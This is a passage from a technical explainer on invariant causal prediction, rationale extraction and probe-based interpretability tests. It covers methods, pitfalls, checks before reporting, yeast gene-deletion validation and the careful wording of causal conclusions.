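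On the original reviews, Zhang and colleagues' method had a higher F1 than invariant rationalization for all three aspects. The gain was large for aroma (39.0 vs. 28.3) and small for appearance (28.0 vs. 26.7) and palate (26.5 vs. 23.8).

Liu, Wang and colleagues instead use d-separation, a rule for reading off a causal diagram which variables are independent once others are known. If the label has no effect on the text, a rationale contains all the direct causes of the label exactly when the unselected words add no information about it. The full text always meets this condition, so the method also limits the length of the rationale. It trains one predictor on both full texts and rationales, and trains the generator to minimize the divergence

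D_KL( P(Y | full text) ‖ P(Y | rationale) ),

which is zero when the two predictions are the same.

The table shows F1 scores on beer reviews with correlated aspects, for rationales that contain about 10% of the text. Liu, Wang and colleagues took the first two rows from an earlier paper.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| Invariant | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
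| D-separation | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |

The method also resisted the deliberate leak described above, with an F1 between 61 and 63 at all three levels. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that it applies more widely than invariant rationalization because nobody has to know in advance which misleading features the environments should expose.

The method has to assume that none of the features is an effect of the label. In the three-variable example, exposure alone fails the d-separation condition, because the test result, an effect of the damage, adds information about the damage even when exposure is known. Only exposure and the test result together satisfy the condition, so the method would include an effect of the damage in the explanation. The assumption may suit labels that annotators assign after reading a text, but it doesn't suit medical records that contain symptoms and test results.

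### Changing the input of a trained model

All these methods train a new model. For a model already in use, the simplest test is still to edit the input and see how the output changes. The table shows the results for three models from the running example when we raise one input at a time by one unit and keep the other fixed. The last column instead shows the average change in the prediction if a worker's actual exposure rises by one unit, which also raises the damage and the test result by one unit each.

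| Model | Exposure changed in the input | Test result changed in the input | Exposure changed in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled (ERM) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| IRMv1 with a large λ | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.05 |
| Exposure only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Editing the input immediately distinguishes the three models, whereas an experiment on real workers would hardly distinguish them, because the test result rises with exposure.

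Removing a feature is less clear-cut than changing it, because something has to take its place. For the earlier patient with exposure 1 and a test result of 3, resetting the test result to 0 lowered the pooled model's prediction by 1.85. Setting it to 1, the average for that exposure, lowers the prediction by only 1.23. Both numbers are correct, but they measure the test result's effect against different baselines. In a neural network, an unusual replacement can also change the output for reasons that have little to do with the missing feature.

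*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a rationale in a text as sufficient if it alone allows a correct classification, and comprehensive if the remaining words do not reveal the label. Researchers commonly test a trained model for sufficiency by keeping only the rationale, and for comprehensiveness by deleting it. If the model can use either of two equally informative sentences, each sentence may pass the first test but fail the second, because deleting one leaves the prediction unchanged even though the model uses that sentence whenever the other is missing.

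Someone also has to decide which features to test. *UNMASK* (2026) partly automates this for text classifiers. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task shouldn't depend on. It writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false, so the same rule applies to every text. Another language model then edits texts to test whether the classifier depends on the pattern. The test is informative only if the edit leaves the rest of the meaning unchanged, which is harder to ensure when editing a sentence than when changing a number in a patient record.

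### Intervening inside the model

A feature can also be present inside a network without affecting its output. Researchers check whether a feature is present with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the feature from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers often remove the probe's direction from the activations and measure how much the network's accuracy falls.

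*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting what a probe reads often leaves the information in place. Suppose a network stores a test result twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. Accuracy collapses if later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs the test result, although a collapse does show that it used the deleted copy.

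Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones or how deeply its brackets are nested. In every case he checked, a newly fitted probe regained the original accuracy after the deletion, for example 0.988 against 0.987 before. He then used an older method that keeps deleting directions until no linear probe does better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy this way, but less than 0.03 when he deleted random subspaces of the same size. One pretrained model had lost only 0.02% when he deleted a single direction, but almost everything after the full deletion.

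The evidence comes from small models and simple tasks, and information stored in a nonlinear form could survive even the full deletion. Deletion can also remove too much when features are correlated. Suppose a network stores exposure and the test result separately and uses only the test result. An analyst who wants to erase exposure deletes its direction first. The test result still predicts exposure, so the procedure deletes the test result too. The network's accuracy then collapses, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the network used exposure. Comparison with random subspaces doesn't prevent this mistake, because they are unlikely to contain the test result. The analyst should therefore check whether probes for the other features still work after the deletion.

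Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared what makes a concept readable with what determines a language model's next token (a word or part of a word). They replaced part of the model Gemma-2-2B with a more interpretable approximation made of many small components. For each prompt, they traced which components contributed to a probe's score and which to the next token. They then removed the components that belonged to only one group, or to both.

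| Components removed | Toxicity score | Tokens changed | Truthfulness score | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Next token only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

A toxicity probe can thus lose more than half its score without any change in the next token, so a high score is not evidence that toxicity influenced the answer. Palit and colleagues also describe the processes behind the concept and the output as separable, but the results support this less well. The "probe only" components are by definition those that the tracing did not link to the next token, so removing them would be expected to change it rarely. Removing the shared components changed many tokens, especially for truthfulness, so the model may use part of what the probe reads. The experiment also measured only changes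 in the next token, while a concept could affect a later part of the answer.

### Internal features across datasets

A probe can also be tested for stability, by fitting it on one dataset and applying it to another. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives a measure of when this should work. Take a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. Among the red shapes, subtract the average activation for circles from the average for squares, which gives a direction u_red. Do the same for the blue shapes to get u_blue. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between them:

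α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

If α = 1, the network represents shape in the same direction for both colors. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, α largely determines how well a probe fitted on red shapes works on blue ones. For example, suppose the activations vary equally in all directions and the averages for squares and circles are four standard deviations apart. If the probe's threshold lies halfway between the two blue averages, its accuracy on blue shapes is 98% for α = 1, 84% for α = 0.5 and 50% for α = 0.

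The same calculation could compare two hospitals instead of two colors. A high α for the test result would mean that the network represents it the same way at both hospitals. But the test could be more precise at one of them, so its relation to the damage could differ even when α = 1. The score also doesn't show whether the network uses the test result in its prediction. Similarly, Palit and colleagues found that, within one model, different prompts shared a core of components behind the same probe, but removing the components specific to the toxicity probe did not change the next token.

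An analyst could check both stability and use by fitting a probe at one hospital, testing it at the other, and then erasing the feature separately at each. If the probe transfers but erasing the feature changes predictions at only one hospital, the network represents the feature similarly at both but relies on it at only one.

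## Checks to make before reporting invariant features

The checks below can guard against many of the failures described so far. They combine published advice with steps inferred from known failures. Their order matters, because some help only if the analyst makes them before seeing the result.

1. Write down the assumed causal directions and what each environment changes. This step follows from the conditions under which Patel proves that invariance identifies the parents.
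2. Check that the environments cover the same feature values, as Patel requires.
3. Count the samples in each environment, merge small environments and cap the number of features, as Wu and colleagues advise.
4. Simulate an outcome with known parents to measure the test's errors. Patel does this with artificial features, and doing it with one's own features is an inferred step.
5. Plant a spurious feature and see whether the method rejects it. This step is inferred.
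6. Repeat the analysis with other random seeds, as Wu and colleagues do, and with each environment left out in turn, which is an inferred step.
7. List every accepted set, and report inclusion probabilities as Wu and colleagues recommend.
8. Treat an empty result as a lack of evidence. This follows from the guarantee of invariant causal prediction (ICP), which an empty report always satisfies.
9. Match the wording of the conclusion to the evidence. This step is inferred from the differences between prediction, causation and reliance.

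### Before the analysis

For each feature, the analyst should note whether it could be a cause of the outcome, an effect of it or neither, and which environments change it. In the three-variable example, exposure is a possible cause and the test result is a probable effect, and the second hospital has more variable exposure and a more precise test. If no hospital changes the test, the analyst knows in advance that the analysis can't rule out the test result. The analyst should also note any way an environment might change the outcome itself, such as by using a different definition of the disease.

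Writing these notes first is important because an analyst who already knows which features passed can easily think of a reason why each might be a cause.

At this stage, Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating how diverse the environments are. If diversity is low, they recommend looking for more varied environments before collecting more samples from similar ones. Their estimate can miss a change in a single feature, so it can't replace the notes.

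The next check is whether the feature ranges overlap across hospitals. A simple way to check is to train a model to predict the hospital from the features. If it is almost always right, few patients at different hospitals are comparable. Adjusting the invariance test doesn't solve this problem. In Patel's linear simulation, the generalized covariance measure rejected the true parents in every run. After he reduced one of its settings from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, it still rejected them in 13% of runs. The analyst can restrict the comparison to the range that the hospitals share, but the conclusion then applies only to that range.

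### Merging environments and capping the number of features

With few samples per environment, even a truly invariant set of features can look unstable. In the Bayesian method of Wu and colleagues, this happens because a small environment's own fit partly captures noise, and so seems to describe the data better than the pooled fit. They prove that adding environments still leads to the right set if this bias is smaller than the real differences that rule out the wrong sets.

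In the three-variable example, the method can select the wrong set when each hospital has few patients. Suppose there are many hospitals of the two original kinds, with ten patients each. The model with exposure has one more coefficient to fit than the model with no features, which makes {X1} look less stable by about 0.07 per patient on the log scale. The real difference that should rule out the empty set is only 0.05, so adding more hospitals of this size would strengthen the method's support for the empty set, which is the wrong answer. With 50 patients per hospital, the bias falls to about 0.01.

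Wu and colleagues suggest two remedies, which are to merge similar conditions into a single environment and to limit each candidate set to few enough features that the analyst can fit a model in every environment. They keep this limit below the number of samples in the smallest environment. In their simulations, the limit was 20 features when the smallest environment had 50 samples.

Merging leaves fewer differences that could expose a wrong set, so several sets may remain plausible. How much the analyst loses depends on which environments are merged. Take three hospitals:

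- The baseline hospital has s² = 1 and t² = 1.
- The second has more variable exposure (s² = 4, t² = 1).
- The third has a more precise test (s² = 1, t² = 1/4).

In a regression on exposure and the test result, the coefficient of the test result is 0.5 in the first hospital (the baseline) and the second, and 0.8 in the third. This difference of 0.3 shows that the test result doesn't belong in the set. If the analyst merges the baseline with the third hospital, the merged group has a coefficient of 0.62, which differs from the second hospital's by 0.12. Detecting this smaller difference takes six or seven times as many patients, even though the merged group is larger. Merging the baseline with the second hospital keeps the difference at 0.3. The notes on what each environment changes are therefore the best guide to merging.

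An automatic rule for merging groups can easily choose the wrong merger. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) group cases by their features, then repeatedly merge the smallest group with the one whose average is closest until every group reaches a minimum size. They use the groups to train a predictor, not to look for causes. In the three-variable example, every feature averages zero at every hospital, so this rule would have no basis for choosing between the two mergers. Grouping cases by feature values also tends to produce groups whose ranges barely overlap.

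A cap that is too low can also mislead. If a disease has five causes and the cap is three, the method never considers the full set. Wu and colleagues show that the probability then concentrates on the allowed set that is closest to invariant. The result can look as certain as a correct one, so the analyst should raise the cap and check whether the selected features change.

### Testing the method on a simulated outcome

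An invariance test's published error rates may not apply to a new data set, because they depend on feature ranges, sample sizes and the shape of the relation between features and outcome. An analyst can measure the error rates on the new data by keeping the real features and simulating the outcome. For example, they could choose exposure and smoking as the parents and compute an artificial damage score for every patient from one fixed formula plus random noise. Exposure and smoking are then an invariant set by construction, so any time the test rejects them, it is wrong.

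Repeating this 500 times with new noise measures a false-rejection rate of 5% to within about two percentage points. The analyst should try several formulas, including a straight line, a rising curve and a curve that levels off. Patel points out that when the shape of the mechanism is unknown, an analyst can't tell from the data whether a test is calibrated.

The same simulation shows how often the test detects a missing parent. Suppose 20% of patients smoke at one hospital and 40% at the other, average exposure is the same at both, and smoking adds one unit of damage, equal to the standard deviation of the noise. The analyst leaves out smoking and compares the average residuals. A test at the 5% level detects the difference 15% of the time with 50 patients per hospital and 82% of the time with 500. If the real analysis has 50 patients per hospital and accepts a set without smoking, that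 is very little evidence that smoking doesn't matter.

Patel warns that in a simulation, the analyst must make all changes to the features before generating the outcome. If the analyst simulates damage first and then adds two units to everyone's exposure at one hospital, patients there will have two units less damage than their recorded exposure predicts. Exposure will then fail the test, even though the formula for damage was the same at both hospitals.

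### Planting a spurious feature

None of the real features is an effect of the simulated outcome, so this simulation can't show whether the method rejects effects. To check that, the analyst can add an artificial effect, for example a second imperfect test made by adding noise to the real damage, with a variance that differs between hospitals. A method that works should reject feature sets that contain this added test.

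The size of the planted change strongly affects how often a test of the slopes at the 5% level would reject the set made up of exposure and the planted feature. The table shows the rejection rates with 50 patients per hospital and a noise variance of 1 at the first hospital.

| Noise variance at the second hospital | Difference in slope | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 91% |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 14% |

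Catching a large planted change is little evidence that the method would catch a subtle one. It is better to plant changes of several sizes and report the smallest one the method reliably catches. Even then, the result doesn't show that the hospitals differ in a way that exposes the real effects, because the analyst created the planted difference and the real test may be equally precise at both hospitals.

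Planting a feature that carries no information is also a useful check. *A Model for the Development of Alzheimer’s Disease* uses a related check from DoWhy, a software library for causal analysis. It shuffles the values of the supposed cause, after which the estimated effect should disappear. In an invariance analysis, a feature shuffled within each hospital is not a descendant of the outcome, so many accepted sets may contain it without error. But if ICP identifies it as a cause in more than about 5% of repetitions, the test is probably rejecting the true parents too often.

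### Repeating the analysis

*Ten quick tips for causal analysis of biomedical omics data* advises analysts to check whether their conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the settings and the set of possible confounders. It also recommends looking for the same result in an independent data set, ideally one based on a different kind of measurement. For methods that involve randomness, the analyst should at least change the seed. When Wu and colleagues compared methods on yeast data, they kept only features that a method selected with all three seeds.

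Leaving out one environment at a time shows which environments a finding depends on. A set of features that is invariant across all hospitals is also invariant across any subset of them. When a hospital is left out, every set that passed before should therefore still pass, and others may pass too, so the features common to all passing sets should stay the same or become fewer. If ICP stops returning exposure when one hospital is left out, the finding depends on what was different at that hospital, and the analyst should check its records with extra care.

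If a feature is identified as invariant only after the analyst removes a hospital, something specific to that hospital may have affected the outcome directly. Suppose three hospitals differ in exposure and test precision, and one of them also uses a looser definition of the disease. With all three included, every set of features may fail the invariance test. Without the unusual hospital, the set {exposure} can pass. The same pattern can occur if the invariance test rejects a set by chance, so the analyst needs independent evidence that the definition was different.

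An analyst who removes hospitals until a cause appears loses ICP's guarantee. Peters and colleagues describe a safer version for cases where at most V environments act on the outcome and nobody knows which. It accepts a set of features that passes in at least one group leaving out at most V environments. The guarantee still holds, but more sets pass. If an analyst uses three hospitals (the baseline, the one with more variable exposure and the one with the more precise test) and allows for one bad hospital, a set has to pass in only one pair. The empty set passes in the pair with equal exposure, so ICP reports nothing. This check therefore needs more environments than the basic analysis.

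### Reporting all the accepted sets

Reporting a single selected set of features doesn't show how many other sets fit the data equally well. Peters and colleagues give an example with 4,739 American pupils and 13 recorded attributes, such as test scores, family income and whether the parents had college degrees. The outcome was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They formed two environments by splitting the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles.

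ICP accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of features. Combining the intervals from all accepted sets left only two features with a 90% confidence interval that excluded zero. A higher test score had a positive effect, and having a father without a college degree had a negative one. An analyst who reported just one accepted set could have presented several other features as causes.

When the list is this long, the analyst can publish it as a data file and print only the smallest accepted sets and the features common to all of them. The share of accepted sets that contain a feature is not the probability that the feature is a cause, because with unlimited data and suitable environments, a harmless non-descendant appears in half of the accepted sets.

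The inclusion probabilities of Wu and colleagues are more informative, but a feature can have a high inclusion probability even when no set of features is invariant, for example because a hospital changed the definition of the disease. The probability then concentrates on the set closest to invariance, so the analyst should also test whether the most probable set is invariant.

ICP can report no causes for two reasons, and the analyst should say which applies. If some feature sets pass the invariance test but have no feature in common, the data don't identify a cause, and more data or more varied environments may help. If no set passes, more data from the same environments are unlikely to help, because an assumption is probably wrong. For example, an environment may act on the outcome, an important cause may be missing, or the model may have the wrong functional form.

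### The yeast experiments

Researchers can rarely check an invariance analysis against known causes. The yeast data mentioned earlier, which Kemmeren and colleagues published in 2014, are an exception. The data cover the activity of 6,170 genes in normal yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack a different gene. If a method predicts that gene A affects gene B, and one of the strains lacks gene A, researchers can look up whether gene B's activity changed in that strain.

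Peters and colleagues tested ICP as follows:

1. They used 160 samples of normal yeast as one environment and the deletion strains as the other.
2. They divided the deletion strains into three blocks, ran ICP with two of them and kept the third as the answer key, so that ICP never saw the deletion used to check a claim.
3. They treated each gene in turn as the outcome and left out any strain in which that gene itself was missing, because such a deletion acts directly on the outcome.
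4. For each outcome, they first selected ten promising genes and then tested sets of up to three.
5. They counted a claimed effect as confirmed if deleting the cause moved the outcome gene into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range.

The deletions confirmed six of ICP's eight checkable effects. A randomly chosen pair had a 9.2% chance of being confirmed, so if the pairs are independent, guessing would produce six or more successes only about once in 70,000 attempts. Four other methods, two based on causal graphs and two on correlation, had only one or two successes among their top eight pairs. ICP clearly did better than chance, but eight pairs are too few to estimate its success rate well. A 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%.

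The result also depended on the settings. Peters and colleagues made no claim about an outcome gene unless at least one set fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. When they lowered this threshold to 0.01, only nine of the 21 checkable claims from the faster version of ICP were confirmed, compared with six of seven from the slower version. The share of confirmed effects was well above 9.2% in every variant they tried.

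The answer key has its own errors. About 2% of unaffected genes fall into the top or bottom 1% by chance, and with 160 normal samples, each tail depends on one or two measurements. Each deletion strain was also measured only once. Peters and colleagues note that a true effect could therefore count as a failure, and that a deletion might have changed other parts of the cell.

A confirmed effect may also be indirect. *Perturbation graphs, invariant causal prediction and causal relations in psychology* explains that changing one variable and watching the others reveals its direct and indirect effects, while ICP aims to find direct causes. If gene A affects gene B only through gene C, deleting A can still change B. Deleting A can therefore confirm that A influences B, but not that A belongs to B's parent set.

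Some confirmed pairs may not reflect normal gene regulation. Several are neighbors on a chromosome, such as YMR104C and YMR103C (systematic yeast gene names follow the order of genes along a chromosome). Deleting a gene can physically disturb the one next to it, so the neighbor's change in activity may be a side effect of the deletion.

### The Bayesian method on the same genes

Wu and colleagues repeated the study with an updated data set that had 262 normal samples. They merged all the deletion strains into one environment and used five blocks instead of three. For each outcome gene, their approximate Bayesian method searched sets of up to 200 genes drawn from all 6,169 others. ICP used only ten genes, which a preliminary regression had selected.

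The Bayesian method made 371 correct predictions when it reported genes with an inclusion probability above 0.5, while ICP made 67 at a significance level of 0.01. The Bayesian method found 27 (40%) of ICP's 67. It also had the highest precision (the share of predictions that are correct) of all the methods compared. Precision matters because a method can make more correct predictions just by reporting more genes. Selecting every gene that correlated with the outcome found 87% of the checkable effects, but only 11% of its predictions were correct.

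Much of this advantage may come from searching all the genes. When Wu and colleagues applied the exact Bayesian method to the ten preselected genes, it had lower precision than the approximate method on the full set. This would make sense if preselection often dropped the true causes, because the method would then choose the least unstable of the remaining sets.

They also compared the results with ten effects that Nicolai Meinshausen, who co-developed ICP, and his colleagues had found in 2016 by running ICP on 50 resampled versions of the data. The deletions had confirmed nine of the ten. The Bayesian method found eight of those nine and did not report the one the deletions had not confirmed. This agreement is encouraging, but it is not an independent replication because the two studies used mostly the same measurements.

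Most predictions remain unchecked, because only 24% of the genes have a deletion strain. For the outcome gene YMR103C, only two of the ten genes with the highest inclusion probabilities could be checked by deletion. Deleting the top-ranked gene, YMR104C, had a clear effect, but deleting YDL036C, whose inclusion probability was below 0.5, did not.

### When no experiment is possible

The yeast results show that testing for invariance can find real effects under favorable conditions. The researchers knew which gene was missing in each strain, but nobody knows all the ways two hospitals differ. The success rate of six out of eight is therefore weak evidence of how often ICP would be right with hospital data.

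The study of American pupils is closer to this situation. Peters and colleagues assume that distance to a college does not directly influence whether a pupil earns a degree and is unrelated to the unexplained part of the outcome. They point out that the distance was fixed before the pupils finished their education, so the degree could not have influenced it. But families who value education may choose to live near a college, and their children may be more likely to earn a degree for the same reason. The test score could also partly reflect unmeasured abilities. Peters and colleagues call the score's effect plausible and present the study only as an example, because they could not verify the answer.

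Patel tried to build a benchmark from real data but reports that his attempts "lost calibration because of the benchmark design". Such a benchmark needs interventions that are strong enough to expose wrong features but still leave the feature ranges overlapping. His published experiments therefore all use synthetic data, and he says they don't show how well the method works in any particular field.

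The yeast data partly avoid this conflict because each deletion strongly changes only some genes. In the merged environment, the activity of any given gene is close to normal in most strains, so the ranges overlap. A few unusual strains can then provide the evidence against a wrong set, and Peters and colleagues warn that analyzing a random subsample can leave those strains out.

Without running an experiment, the analyst can test the result at a hospital that was not included in the analysis. This shows whether the relation is stable, but a feature that is an effect of the outcome could also pass. A planned change gives better evidence about causation. If a factory installs better ventilation on a date chosen for budget reasons, the analyst can predict how much damage should fall and compare the prediction with what happens. The comparison is most convincing if similar factories without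 new ventilation show no such fall.

### Wording the conclusion

The following table lists the strongest sentence that each finding supports.

| Finding | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|
| A set passes, but the test's power is low or unknown | "We found no evidence that the relation differs between these hospitals." |
| A set passes, and simulations show high power | "Any difference between these hospitals is probably smaller than the differences our test could detect." |
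| ICP names exposure, and simulations show few false rejections | "Exposure is a cause of the damage, provided that no hospital changes how damage arises and no important cause is missing." |
| Exposure has an inclusion probability of 0.9 | "Under our model and prior, exposure probably belongs to the most nearly invariant set." |
| Some sets pass but share no feature | "These data do not identify a cause." |
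| No set passes | "An assumption is probably wrong, or the test rejected a valid set by chance." |
| The set predicts equally well at an unused hospital | "The relation also held at one new hospital." |
| Editing the feature changes a model's output | "This model uses the feature." |
| Changing the feature in a controlled experiment changes the outcome | "The feature affects the outcome, directly or through other variables." |

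A report should state the conditions in the same sentence as the claim, since many readers will see only the abstract. For the original two hospitals, the sentence could be: "Across two hospitals that differed in exposure and test precision, only exposure had a stable relation to damage, which suggests that exposure is a cause, provided that patients at both hospitals develop damage in the same way and we have not missed a common cause."
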